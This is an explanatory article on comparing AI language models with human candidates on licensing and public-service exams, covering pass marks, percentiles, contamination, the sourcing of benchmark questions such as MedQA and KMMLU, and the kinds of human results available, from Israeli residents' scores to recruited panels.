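# Using professional licensing and public-service examinations as a human baseline for evaluating AI models

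## What these exams are for and why AI scores are compared with them

One way to judge an AI model is to give it an exam written for people and compare its score with theirs. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text (and often images) and produce text. Researchers mostly test them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks assembled to test machines. Unlike most benchmarks, exams for lawyers, doctors or civil servants come with results from large numbers of people who answered the same questions under supervision, with their careers at stake. These results can serve as a human baseline, which is the human result or set of results that an evaluator compares with the model's score.

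### Clearing a minimum and competing for a post

A licensing exam, such as a bar exam for lawyers or a medical licensing exam, is one that a person must pass to practise a regulated profession. A patient cannot easily tell a competent surgeon from an incompetent one, so a state or professional body sets a minimum and refuses a licence to anyone who falls below it. A candidate who scores far above the minimum gets the same licence as one who barely passes, and in principle the result does not depend on how many others pass.

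A public-service exam ranks or screens applicants for a limited number of government or publicly allocated posts. India recruits its senior civil servants this way. Spain fills specialist training posts for doctors through an exam called the MIR, and doctors who rank higher choose their posts earlier.

Suppose 1,000 people sit an exam marked out of 100, and 400 of them score 60 or more. If the exam is for a licence and the pass mark is 60, all 400 get a licence. If it is for 50 posts, only the top 50 are appointed, and the cutoff is the 50th-best score, say 83. If next year's candidates prepare better and every score rises by five marks, more people get licences, but there are still only 50 appointments and the cutoff rises to 88.

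This difference determines what a tester can claim about a model. A licensing exam can establish that the model passed or failed, while a public-service exam can establish that it would have come 40th, say, or missed the cut. In the example, a score of 70 earns a licence but no post. The exam's purpose also affects its questions. A licensing body most needs to separate candidates just above the minimum from those just below it, so it has little reason to include questions that only the best one percent can answer. A commission with 50 posts and 1,000 applicants needs some questions that difficult.

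### Items, pass marks and percentiles

An item is one exam question with its answer options, if any. For example, a question that asks how long a dismissed employee has to file a claim and lists four possible periods is one item. An essay question with no options is also one item.

*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) is an early example of comparing a model with a human baseline. It tested a GPT model on multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam and compared its results with the average scores that the National Conference of Bar Examiners had reported for human candidates. The model trailed those averages by about 17 percent but scored clearly above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

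The pass mark is the lowest score that counts as a pass, and it can combine several minimums. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, gave AI models the exams for 14 Korean professional licences. Most of these require at least 40 percent in every subject and an average of at least 60 percent. A candidate who scores 95, 90 and 35 averages 73 but fails because of the 35. OpenAI's o1 model answered 78.1 percent of the questions correctly and passed 10 of the 14 exams. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, answered 77.7 percent correctly and passed 12. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that balance across subjects matters. The same pattern could also occur if a model scored well above the pass mark on some exams, which would raise its overall accuracy without adding passes.

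A percentile is the percentage of people in a reference group who scored below a given score. If 850 of 1,000 candidates scored lower than you, you are at the 85th percentile. When an exam has only a few possible scores, even the top score can fall well below the 100th percentile. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 got 5 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement (AP) Biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The report's chart puts this at the 85th percentile, the highest possible for that exam, because 15 percent of the students also got a 5.

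### How exams became a yardstick for AI

That report, from March 2023, did more than any other document to make human exams a familiar measure of AI. Its table of exam results has 34 rows. Most are American school and admissions exams: 15 AP subjects, the SAT for college entry, the LSAT for law school and the GRE for graduate school. Others are contests in mathematics, science and programming, and three levels of wine theory exams for sommeliers. Only one is a licensing exam, the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states share, and none is a public-service exam.

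The table was striking because OpenAI gave an estimated percentile among human test-takers in 26 of its 34 rows. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213. OpenAI put these scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles, but Eric Martínez's *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* disputes the 90th-percentile figure. GPT-4 ranked much lower elsewhere, falling below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests and somewhere between the 8th and the 22nd in AP English Literature. But Martínez doubts that any other GPT-4 capability received as much publicity as its bar exam performance.

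Two other developers published exam tables the following year. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) covered the LSAT, the GRE, three school mathematics contests and the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, on which Anthropic's best model scored 85 percent and GPT-4 scored 75.7 percent. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) had a longer table of admissions and school exams but no licensing exam. Only OpenAI's table compared models with people; the other two compared models only with each other, although *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a paper critical of the practice, describes all three tables as similar. Meta also gave most of its results as plain percentages, such as 81.1 percent on the LSAT for its largest model. The LSAT has its own scoring scale, so readers would have to convert that figure to find out how many law-school applicants it would beat. By 2024,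 developers were using human exams much as they used any other benchmark.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since dropped the exam tables from their main launch documents. According to AI News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*, OpenAI highlighted evaluations that imitate professional workflows, including GDPval, when it launched the model in 2025. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists results for computer use, professional work, coding, academic questions, health, cybersecurity and several other areas, but none from a licensing or admissions exam. Two of its benchmarks have "exam" in their names, but neither is used to license or select people. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, is a set of 2,500 questions that its makers designed to be hard even for specialists.

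The summary of capabilities in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also includes no exams. The capabilities chapter covers law with a Legal Agent Benchmark instead of the bar exam, and medicine with HealthBench Professional. Two months later, the results table on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* included the Remote Labor Index (41.3 percent) and AutomationBench, a test of business workflows (51.4 percent). Press coverage has changed too. In 2023 journalists repeated the bar exam percentile, but The Next Web (2026) reported the arrival of GPT-6 Astra with its scores on abstract puzzles, research mathematics and command-line work.

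The change probably happened because the exams no longer distinguished between models. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, five of the seven models scored 100 percent on AP Psychology. An exam with scores this high is no use to a developer who wants to show that this year's model beats last year's, but such an exam may still help someone find out whether a model meets the standard expected of a pharmacist, since that standard does not change when models improve.

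When the big American developers stopped reporting exam results, they also mostly stopped publishing human scores for comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, but its launch page gives no figure for a capable office worker. The page does include a human comparison for ARC-AGI-3, in which the model has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels, but that baseline had to be created for the purpose. Researchers elsewhere still use exams that come with a human standard, and the Korean study is one of the more careful examples.

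### The case for exam baselines

*Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, gives the basic reason for using exams as baselines: unlike artificial benchmarks, the bar exam exists to measure the human ability to solve legal problems. Supporters can point to several more specific advantages, but each depends on a condition that an evaluator has to check.

Exam bodies employ subject experts to write the questions, and those experts have no stake in how any AI model performs. Some modern benchmarks lack this independence. Several of the results on the OpenAI launch page, for example, come from tests marked as internal, so the company selling the model also controls the test. Licensing bodies also write and replace questions as part of their normal work. Building a good independent benchmark from scratch is possible but expensive, as Hong and colleagues point out, because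 somebody has to pay experts to write the questions and later to replace them.

This advantage holds only if the benchmark reproduces the official questions and answers accurately. An earlier Korean benchmark, KMMLU, took its questions from websites where people had uploaded old exams. Hong and colleagues checked its test questions with the help of an AI model and found errors in 7.66 percent of them. Some questions revealed their own answers, and others were ill-posed or garbled. For their new benchmark, they downloaded the exams from government websites, converted them to text by machine and had people check the conversion.

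These exams also provide human results that are free to the evaluator and typically cover far more people than a research budget could pay for. An evaluator who builds a new test has to recruit people to sit it, and those paid a small fee may not try very hard. Exam candidates have often studied for months or years.

The comparison helps only if the exam body has published sufficiently detailed results for the same edition that the model sits, and if it is clear who the candidates were. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on two 2022 mathematics contests, their score distributions had not yet been published. It used the distributions from November 2021 instead, and could place GPT-4 only somewhere between the 45th and the 66th percentile on one of the contests. Practice papers raise a related difficulty, because the results of real candidates come from the licensing exam, which has different questions.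 Anthropic, for example, took its bar exam questions from an official 2021 practice exam.

Many exams also appear in a new edition every year, which helps evaluators avoid contamination, the presence of exam questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. A model trained on the questions may be recalling the answers, and *Caveat Lector* treats it as a necessary assumption that GPT-4 had potentially seen every earlier bar exam question along with its answer. Most benchmarks leak into training data as they age, but an annual exam provides new questions that the evaluator doesn't have to write. Hong and colleagues use only the most recent year's papers and have committed to updating their benchmark each year. They searched a large public collection of web text for matches and flagged 1.88 percent of the old KMMLU questions and none of the 2,822 in the new benchmark.

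The exam must be held after the model's training cutoff, the date after which no material entered its training data, and its questions must be new. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1. If that is also the training cutoff, the model may have seen the questions from an exam held in March 2026, while an exam held in October 2026 is safe unless the examiners reused old questions. Anthropic released the next version of the model in November, and an exam body that holds one sitting a year cannot produce new exams that often.

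An official syllabus also settles in advance what the test will cover, so an evaluator cannot quietly leave out the subjects in which a favoured model is weak. In the Korean study, several leading models met the pass criteria for most of the medical licences but almost none of the legal ones. A benchmark translated from English would have obscured this difference. Hong and colleagues found large gaps between scores on their exams and scores on such a translation, above all in law, where the right answer depends on the country.

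But the syllabus protects against selective testing only when the model takes the whole exam and each part carries its official weight. Evaluators often leave parts out. Meta excluded every question with an image, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Hong and colleagues replaced images with written descriptions where they could, but acknowledge that they cannot fully reproduce exams that rely heavily on pictures. A medical exam without its scans and photographs does not cover the same syllabus that doctors were tested on.

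The last advantage is that people outside the field understand the result. They know what it means to pass the medical licensing exam, but would need an explanation of a score of 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Exam results appeal even more to regulators, because the state already applies the pass mark to people. Hong and colleagues argue similarly that anyone planning to deploy a model as a legal assistant should first make sure it can meet professional certification standards.

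Exam results are easy to understand but also easy to misread, so the evaluator has to say which exam and edition the model took, what the pass mark was, and which reference group any percentile is based on. The comparison also depends on a pass meaning the same thing for a model as for a person, which critics such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, speaking to VentureBeat, doubt.

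## Choosing an exam and obtaining its questions

An evaluator first chooses a profession and a country, then an edition of the exam, then the papers within that edition, and finally a source for the questions. The source often determines whether any human results apply.

### Profession and country

The profession should match the claim the evaluator wants to make, because a model's scores can differ widely between neighbouring occupations. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models True Healthcare Jacks-of-All-Trades?*, collected official exam questions for 20 health professions in Taiwan. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model they tested, answered 89.9 percent of the physicians' questions correctly, 69.3 percent of the dentists' and 50.1 percent of those for practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine. Models have improved since, but their results still varied between professions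 a year later. None of the models Hong and colleagues tested passed the exams for judicial scriveners or public accountants, even those that passed most of the medical exams.

The choice of country matters most when the profession applies national law. Korea's judicial scriveners have no direct American equivalent, and its labour attorneys hold a separate licence, while American labour lawyers need only ordinary admission to the bar. The correct answer to one question in the Korean accountancy exam is that a stock split needs a special resolution of the shareholders under Article 329-2 of the Commercial Act. Someone trained in another country's company law could get this wrong without being a worse accountant.

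Evaluators without a local exam available often translate a foreign test, usually MMLU, an English benchmark that ranges from school subjects to professional law and medicine. OpenAI has published a version of it in Korean and other languages. Hong and colleagues found a gap in law scores between the Korean version and real Korean exams. Better translation would not close that gap, because the translated questions would still test American law.

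Son, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *KMMLU*, add that translated benchmarks tend to contain unnatural wording and assume familiarity with English slang and culture. They built their own benchmark entirely from Korean exams. GPT-4 had the best overall score on it, just under 60 percent, but got only 35 percent in Korean history, where HyperCLOVA X, a model made for Korean, got 44 percent. (By 2025 OpenAI's o1 had reached 81.1 percent on a harder selection from the same benchmark.)

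Translated questions also lack comparable human results, because nobody sat the translated paper. The original candidates answered in their own language after studying their own country's rules.

### Edition and papers

An edition held after the model's training cutoff is the safest against contamination. Recent editions are also preferable because laws and clinical guidelines change, so an old answer key may now be wrong. *MedMCQA*, a benchmark of Indian medical questions, includes entrance-exam items from as far back as 1991, according to *Medmarks* (2026). A model that follows current guidelines could lose marks on some of them.

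A single edition of an exam is a small sample. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) applied the official pass rules of the Korean medical licensing exam to the 2022 and 2023 editions. Of 32 general-purpose open models, nine passed the 2022 edition and 12 passed the 2023 edition. The benchmark omits one question type and some items with images, leaving 281 questions from 2022 and 307 from 2023, which may explain some of the difference. Whatever the cause, a model near the pass mark can pass or fail depending on which year the evaluator picks. *KokushiMD-10* (2025) covers five years of exams in ten Japanese health professions and scores each of the 50 exams against its own official threshold. However, older exams have had more time to end up in training data.

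Candidates for Korean licences often have to pass a second or third stage with written answers. Hong and colleagues left these stages out because they collected only multiple-choice questions. For some licences, a model that passes on their benchmark has therefore passed only one of the required stages.

Dropping even one subject from an exam can change whether a model passes. Luo and colleagues removed subjects such as pharmaceutical administration and regulations because the rules apply only in Taiwan. Removing them makes sense for a benchmark of general health knowledge, but not for a comparison with licensed pharmacists. In the Korean study, o3-mini, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 4 Maverick all scored above 85 percent on the pharmacist exam but failed because they scored below the minimum in its law subject. All three would probably have passed if that subject had been dropped.

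### Practice questions and the borrowed 60 percent

Once the exam papers are chosen, the questions can come from the exam body's own files, from websites where people have posted old exams, or from practice material written to resemble the exam. The official files contain the questions that candidates answered, and website copies may too, if nobody has garbled the questions or mixed several exams together. Practice material contains questions that candidates did not answer in the exam.

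The 12,723 American questions in MedQA came from the question banks of three websites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. Researchers routinely treat them as a stand-in for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which future doctors take in stages called Steps. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), for example, lists their source as "US licensing exam". *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MedQA, says that its 61,097 questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan include both real exam questions and mock test questions. The Taiwanese questions came from official papers.

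Jin and colleagues do not say which American questions, if any, appeared in a real exam, so it is safest to treat them all as practice questions. Luo and colleagues also classify MedQA as a dataset whose source cannot be verified. They list textbooks as the source, but Jin and colleagues supplied those textbooks as reading material for models to search.

Jin and colleagues drew the 1,273 questions in the American test set at random from the pool. They also deleted one wrong option from each American question, leaving four, to comply with fair-use law. They published no human score because, they said, candidates' results vary too much, from nearly full marks to failing.

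Other researchers supplied the human figures later. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) gave 60 percent as the human passing score on MedQA's American questions and 87 percent as the expert score. They reported that OpenAI's Codex model had reached the passing score with 60.2 percent, and in 2023 they added that Meta's Llama 2 70B had passed with 62.5 percent. Nananukul and Kejriwal were still using both human figures in November 2026, but all 14 of their models scored between 67.5 and 94.7 percent, so the passing score no longer distinguished between models.

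The 60 percent figure matches the exam body's guidance. According to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*, examinees typically need to answer about 60 percent of questions correctly to pass, but the exact share varies by Step and by form (one version of the exam). This rule of thumb applies to MedQA only if MedQA's questions are as hard as those on a typical USMLE form, and checking that would require people who had answered both sets of questions.

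There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over. Deleting a wrong option makes guessing easier. Suppose a candidate knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random among *n* options. The expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

A candidate who knows half the answers and guesses the rest would average 60 percent with five options and 62.5 percent with four. On this simple model, the borrowed pass mark should rise to 62.5 percent, which is what Llama 2 scored. Codex scored 60.2 percent, or about 766 correct answers, only two more than the 764 needed for 60 percent. The sampling error on a test of this length is about 2.7 percentage points either way.

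Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested their models on 303 USMLE-style practice questions from Medbullets, one of the sites that supplied MedQA. Every model scored between 5.5 and 16.2 percentage points lower on this set than on MedQA. Llama 3.1 8B got 67.5 percent on MedQA and 57.4 percent on the Medbullets questions, so whether it passes at a 60 percent mark depends on which practice questions are used.

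Whether a model passes can depend on using the exam's own pass mark. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (2023, since updated with newer models) uses a medical exam that has a pass mark of 56 percent and human results for each question. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 3.5 Mini, passed with 57.6 and 59.5 percent, but both would have failed under the familiar 60 percent mark.

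USMLE's *performance data* show that 25,126 examinees from American MD-granting schools took the real Step 1 in 2025, and 91 percent passed. They did not take MedQA's test set, so an evaluator cannot rank a model's MedQA score among theirs. The evaluator can report that a model answered 94.7 percent of MedQA's questions correctly, but not that it passed the USMLE. MedQA remains useful for comparing models.

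### Questions collected from websites

Questions from real exams can also lose their human baseline, as happened with the Korean benchmark KMMLU. Son and colleagues used automatic crawling to collect 371,002 questions from 533 sources, including licensing exams, the college entrance exam and the Public Service Aptitude Test, which screens applicants for government posts. After removing duplicates, parsing errors and questions with fewer than four options, they had 243,777 left. They set aside 35,030 for the test set and most of the rest for training models.

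Son and colleagues also gathered human accuracy figures for about 90 percent of the exams, and these averaged 62.6 percent. They suggest that a score above 80 percent on KMMLU is equivalent to the minimum performance of a human expert, because most of the licensing exams in the dataset require 80 percent to pass. That mark is too strict for KMMLU's test set, which they built from the questions with the lowest human accuracy. For example, a candidate who answers 95 percent of the easier half of an exam correctly and 65 percent of the harder half passes with 80 percent, but would score only 65 percent on a test made from the harder half. They also warn against direct comparison with the human figures, because the exams and their candidates differ so much.

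The dataset was public for six months before its creators finalised it. Users reported five issues, which led to changes in 741 questions, and a manual copyright review found no further errors. In their later audit, Hong and colleagues distinguished four types of error and put the share of faulty questions at 7.66 percent. They used a text-matching rule to find leaked answers and GPT-4o to help find the other errors, so the counts are estimates.

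| Error type | What is wrong | Questions | Effect on a model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | The question contains its own answer | 42 (0.1%) | Raises it |
| Ill-posed question | A table, figure or other necessary information is missing | 512 (1.5%) | Lowers it |
| Notation error | A formula or unit is wrong, such as m2 for m² | 846 (2.4%) | Lowers it |
| Poor clarity | Faulty grammar or spacing obscures the meaning | 1,284 (3.7%) | Lowers it |

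Leaked answers are too few to affect the overall score much. Even if all 42 turned a wrong answer into a right one, the score would rise by only about 0.1 points. The other three types of fault affect about 7.5 percent of the test set. If a model answers 75 percent of sound questions correctly and 60 percent of these faulty ones, its overall score falls to about 73.9 percent.

This loss is unfair to the model if the fault came from copying the question, because the people who sat the exam had the figure and saw the unit printed correctly.

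Hong and colleagues also found that 5.36 percent of the test questions duplicated others in the test set, despite the earlier cleaning. Duplicates test the same knowledge twice and make the test smaller than it looks. The test set also had a 5.46 percent overlap with the training set, so a developer who trains a model on KMMLU's training questions, as Son and colleagues intended, also trains it on part of the test. Even without the training set, a model could have picked up the 1.88 percent of KMMLU that matched a public collection of web text.

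### Building from selected exams and official files

Hong and colleagues responded with two new benchmarks. For KMMLU-Redux, they kept only questions from 100 national technical qualifications in fields such as construction and chemistry, all requiring a bachelor's degree or at least nine years' experience. They used the most recent exam for each. They had seven small models attempt the questions and discarded any that four or more answered correctly, which removed 38.6 percent. They then reviewed the remaining questions by hand and removed duplicates and questions that matched web text, leaving 2,587.

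KMMLU-Redux is cleaner than KMMLU but less like any exam people sat. Removing questions that are easy for small models changes each exam's difficulty, so the original pass mark no longer applies. The filtering also lowers the scores of the models used for it. Llama 3.2 3B, one of those models, scored 17.6 percent on KMMLU-Redux, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

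Cleaning and filtering the questions barely changed how models ranked. The rank correlation between KMMLU and KMMLU-Redux scores was 0.995, where 1 would mean an identical order, so either benchmark would work for comparing models with each other. The choice matters more when comparing models with people, because that comparison depends on the scores themselves, which were lower on KMMLU-Redux.

KMMLU-Pro, a set of 2,822 questions from 14 professional licensing exams, stays closer to the original exams because it uses the government's own files. After GPT-4o converted these files to text, 23 annotators spent eight working days correcting errors and rebuilding tables, which cost about $14,000. The annotators didn't need to be subject experts because the official files included the answers.

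The questions for physicians, dentists, pharmacists and lawyers came from earlier research datasets, so an evaluator would have to check those separately. Hong and colleagues also dropped questions with images they could not describe in words and those with more than one accepted answer. Some licences have few questions left, with 109 for patent attorneys and 150 each for lawyers and physicians. On a 150-question exam, each question is worth two-thirds of a percentage point.

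Each annual update of KMMLU-Pro uses questions from exams with their own candidates and pass marks. An evaluator therefore has to update the human results along with the questions, and state which edition each score comes from.

Official questions may still test little more than memory. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to label what each question requires, and found that recall alone was enough for 73.6 percent of the questions in KMMLU-Redux and 50.6 percent of those in KMMLU-Pro. Removing easy questions evidently did not remove recall questions, since an obscure fact can be hard too. Across the Korean benchmarks in the study, three Korean models answered 60.0 percent correctly when they had to decide which of several competing rules governed a case, compared with 88.5 percent when the question stated how the relevant knowledge applied. An evaluator who wants to test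 judgement should check how many of an exam's questions need only recall before choosing it.

### Questions drafted by AI

Kim and colleagues then had a model write new questions, which creates a different problem of provenance. They gave GPT-5.5 existing Korean exam questions and asked for versions that needed the same knowledge but more skill in applying it. The same model audited the 1,964 drafts against 11 criteria. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, then tried to answer them, and any draft it got right counted as too easy. After one round of revision, 623 drafts remained. Human annotators checked 301 of these and approved 252 unchanged and 35 after further revision, for a final set of 287.

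These questions are suited to testing whether models fail because they lack knowledge or because they misapply it. The human results from the exams they are based on do not apply to them, because no candidates took these questions and a model's mistakes helped determine how hard they are, much as in KMMLU-Redux.

If an exam body used AI to draft questions for an official paper, a related model might guess the answers more easily from the wording or the wrong options, even though the candidates' results would still be real human results. An evaluator should therefore ask the exam body who or what drafted each question, and report the model's score with and without any that AI helped draft.

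## Assembling the results of human candidates

The best human results are the individual scores of everyone who sat the same exam paper as the model, but exam bodies seldom release them. Most evaluators have to use weaker baselines, and the kind they find limits what they can claim.

| Human baseline | Example of a claim it can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual official scores | The model scored higher than 75 percent of candidates | Usually, how candidates did on each question |
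| Published score distribution | The model scored higher than somewhere between 70 and 80 percent of candidates | The same, and usually the scores of subgroups |
| Success rate for each question | The model got 70 percent of these questions right, and the average candidate got 62 percent | How widely candidates' scores varied, and so the model's rank |
| Newly recruited panel | The model outscored these people, working under these conditions | The preparation and motivation of real candidates |
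| Expert estimate | The model scored about as well as the evaluators think an expert would | Any measured result for the test |
| Pass mark alone | The model would have passed | How many people did better or worse |

The pass mark comes last because it supports only one comparison, whether a model scores above or below it. This can still be more reliable than a comparison with an expert estimate, because the exam body applies the same mark to human candidates.

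### Individual scores: the Israeli specialist exams

In *GPT versus Resident Physicians* (2024), Uriel Katz, Eran Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 2022 exams that Israeli residents (doctors training in a specialty) take for a specialist licence. The Israeli Medical Association gave them the most detailed kind of baseline, the official scores of all 849 residents who had taken the exams in five core specialties. Cohen told Ynetnews that most countries don't share such data (*Israeli study shows ChatGPT scores better than doctors in license exams*).

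Each model took each exam 120 times, because a model's answers can vary between runs. The researchers calculated the model's percentile among the residents in that specialty and reported the median. The official pass mark was 65 percent.

| Specialty | GPT-4's median percentile | 95% confidence interval | Median score above the pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | 74.7 | 66.2–81.0 | Yes |
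| Internal medicine | 56.6 | 44.0–65.7 | Yes |
| General surgery | 44.4 | 38.9–55.5 | Yes |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 23.4 | 14.8–44.5 | No |
| Paediatrics | 17.4 | 9.6–30.9 | Yes |

GPT-3.5 failed all five exams. GPT-4 failed only obstetrics and gynaecology, and Stewart-Williams notes in *A New Milestone for ChatGPT* that it came close to passing that exam. By 2025, several leading models met the pass criteria for most of the Korean medical licences that Hong and colleagues tested.

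The last two rows show why it helps to have both a pass mark and individual scores. Judged by the pass marks alone, GPT-4 did better in paediatrics, which it passed, than in obstetrics and gynaecology, which it failed. But it outscored only 17 percent of residents in paediatrics, compared with 23 percent in obstetrics and gynaecology, so it did worse in paediatrics relative to the residents. Together, the pass marks and scores also show that at most 17 percent of the paediatrics residents failed, while at least 23 percent of those in obstetrics and gynaecology did.

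The confidence intervals are wide, especially in obstetrics and gynaecology. The exams had 655 questions in total, about 131 each, so one question is worth about three-quarters of a percentage point. If many residents have similar scores, a few more correct answers can move a model past a large share of them.

The models' exam also differed from the residents'. According to *LLMs' Comparable Performance to Physicians on Medical Board Examination*, a summary of the study, the researchers translated the questions from Hebrew into English and excluded those that required interpreting images. Translation could have helped the models, which were trained on far more English than Hebrew, or hurt them if it garbled a question. If the residents' official scores included the image questions, the percentiles compare scores on slightly different exams, and a radiograph that most residents read easily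 would have raised their scores but not GPT-4's.

Researchers no longer have to exclude questions with images. *GPT-4o vs. residency exams in ophthalmology* used 600 questions from Israeli exams held between 2020 and 2023, and 221 of the questions included images.

Anyone reusing the Israeli exams should also check how to mark them, because some questions have more than one correct answer, as Katz and Cohen (2023) warn on the dataset page for *NEJM Medical Board Residency Exams Question Answering Benchmark*. In their example, the key lists both B and C for a question about where the body secretes the hormone ghrelin.

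GPT-4 scored higher than about three-quarters of the residents who took the 2022 psychiatry exam, but most Israeli psychiatrists were not in the sample, so the study does not show that GPT-4 outscored three-quarters of them. Healthcare Innovation's news article *For the First Time, GPT Outperforms Medical Students on Board Exams* (2024) also misdescribed the comparison group by calling the residents students, although they were already practising physicians.

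### Score distributions and success rates

An evaluator who can't get individual scores can often find the score distribution. Suppose an exam body reports that 400 of 1,000 candidates scored below 60 and another 300 scored between 60 and 69. A model that scores 65 is then between the 40th and 70th percentiles. Narrower bands would give a more precise percentile.

A few summary figures are enough to compare a model with human candidates if its score falls outside their range. In October 2022, 321 family medicine residents at the University of Toronto took a progress test, which tracks how much they have learned. According to *Assessment of Resident and AI Chatbot Performance*, their scores averaged 56.9 percent and ranged from 41.7 to 72.2 percent. GPT-4 scored 82.4 percent, higher than any resident. GPT-3.5 scored 57.4 percent, close to the average, but the mean and range are not enough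 to determine its percentile.

Total scores, whether individual or in bands, are a problem when the model skips part of the paper. If it cannot answer 20 of 100 questions, the evaluator needs to know how candidates did on the other 80, which can't be worked out from their totals.

A question's item facility is the share of test-takers who answer it correctly. The average item facility of the remaining 80 questions is the average candidate's score on them. Comparing a model's errors with the item facilities also shows whether it fails on the questions people find hard or on different ones.

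Item facilities, the proportions of candidates who answer each question correctly, are not enough to rank a model against the candidates. If 60 percent of candidates answer each question correctly on a 100-question exam, every candidate might score about 60, or half might score 90 and the other half 30. A model that scores 70 would beat every candidate in the first case but only half of them in the second.

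### Recruiting people when there are no published results

The human baseline for KoGEM, a set of 1,524 questions on Korean grammar, combines published success rates with results from recruited participants. In *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the questions from the college entrance exam, a mock version of it for high-school students, the high-school equivalency exam and the civil-service exam. For the first two, they used success rates for each question, based on more than 10,000 responses and published by Megastudy, a private education company.

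The researchers found no public results for the equivalency exam or the civil-service exam, so they recruited 352 people through a research company. First-year university students answered the equivalency questions because they had recently completed the same curriculum. Current civil servants, aged from their teens to their sixties, answered the civil-service questions. Each question received at least ten answers, each costing about $0.24. Nobody answered more than 20 questions, and participants had to give a short reason for each choice, which may have discouraged careless clicking.

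The two kinds of baseline differ first in precision. If a share *p* of people would answer a question correctly and *n* people try it, the standard error of the measured success rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a question that half of people get right, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten answers and half a point with 10,000, so ten answers are too few to show whether a particular question is hard. The average over a hundred questions is much more reliable because the errors largely cancel out.

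A larger panel of civil servants would still differ from the exam candidates in preparation and motivation. The candidates had prepared, and their results mattered to them. The civil servants already had their jobs, had nothing to gain from a high score and may have last studied Korean grammar decades earlier. On the national exam for grade 7, the harder of the two grades tested, they averaged 43.4 percent, where guessing would have given 25 percent. An applicant who had spent a year preparing would probably have done better.

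The source of the human results may have affected how the models compared with people. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored below the human average on the papers with published success rates, which were the college entrance exam and all three years of the mock exam. It scored above the human average on the papers taken by recruits, which were the equivalency exam and all four civil-service papers. It trailed by 20 percentage points on the college entrance questions (45.7 against 65.9 percent) and led by six on the national grade 7 civil-service questions.

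Weak motivation among the recruits would produce this pattern, but the questions could too. The civil-service papers have more questions on vocabulary and spelling rules, and Kim and colleagues argue that people do relatively poorly on these items because the items require memorisation. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give recruits some of the college entrance questions and compare their results with the published rates. OpenAI's o1-preview, also from 2024, beat the human average on all nine papers, so the choice of baseline affected only the size of its lead.

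Published success rates may not cover every question in a benchmark. Megastudy, a private company, has published them only since 2016, but KoGEM's college entrance questions go back to 1994 and its mock exam questions to 2006. If the older questions have no human results, the human and model averages cover different questions. Megastudy's figures may also overrepresent its own customers.

The advantage of a recruited panel over official results is that the evaluator controls the conditions, so the panel can answer exactly the questions the model answered, with the same reference materials. An evaluator may also have to recruit working civil servants to compare a model with them rather than with applicants. KoGEM's civil-service baseline is better suited to that comparison.

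### Expert estimates and pass marks

MMLU, the English benchmark that evaluators often translate, has the best-known estimate of expert accuracy. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8 percent across the benchmark's 57 subjects. For subjects drawn from real exams, they used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which was around 87 percent for the USMLE. Where they had no such figure, they made an educated guess, and they combined all the figures into the overall estimate.

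The 89.8 percent expert accuracy on MMLU is an estimate, and no expert or group of experts achieved that score. The USMLE candidates answered different questions from those in MMLU, whose medical items came from practice material. The estimate also combines strong candidates in medicine, law and many other fields, and no single person belongs to all these groups. Scoring at the 95th percentile doesn't make a candidate an expert, and the estimate would have been lower if Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen the 90th percentile, or higher with the 99th.

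The only human result they measured was 34.5 percent, from crowdworkers without specialist training. A model that scores 92 percent is therefore far above the crowdworkers, who took the test, and slightly above the expert score, which is only an estimate. The 87 percent figure for the USMLE matches the expert score that Liévin and colleagues used for MedQA.

A pass mark is more reliable if the evaluator knows what it is. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) tested ten models on sample exams bought from the International Association of Privacy Professionals for its certificates in privacy and AI governance. The association requires a scaled score of 300 out of 500 and does not disclose how it converts correct answers into that score. Witherspoon and colleagues write in one place that 85 percent correct is generally enough to pass, and in another that the pass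 mark corresponds to roughly 66 to 83 percent.

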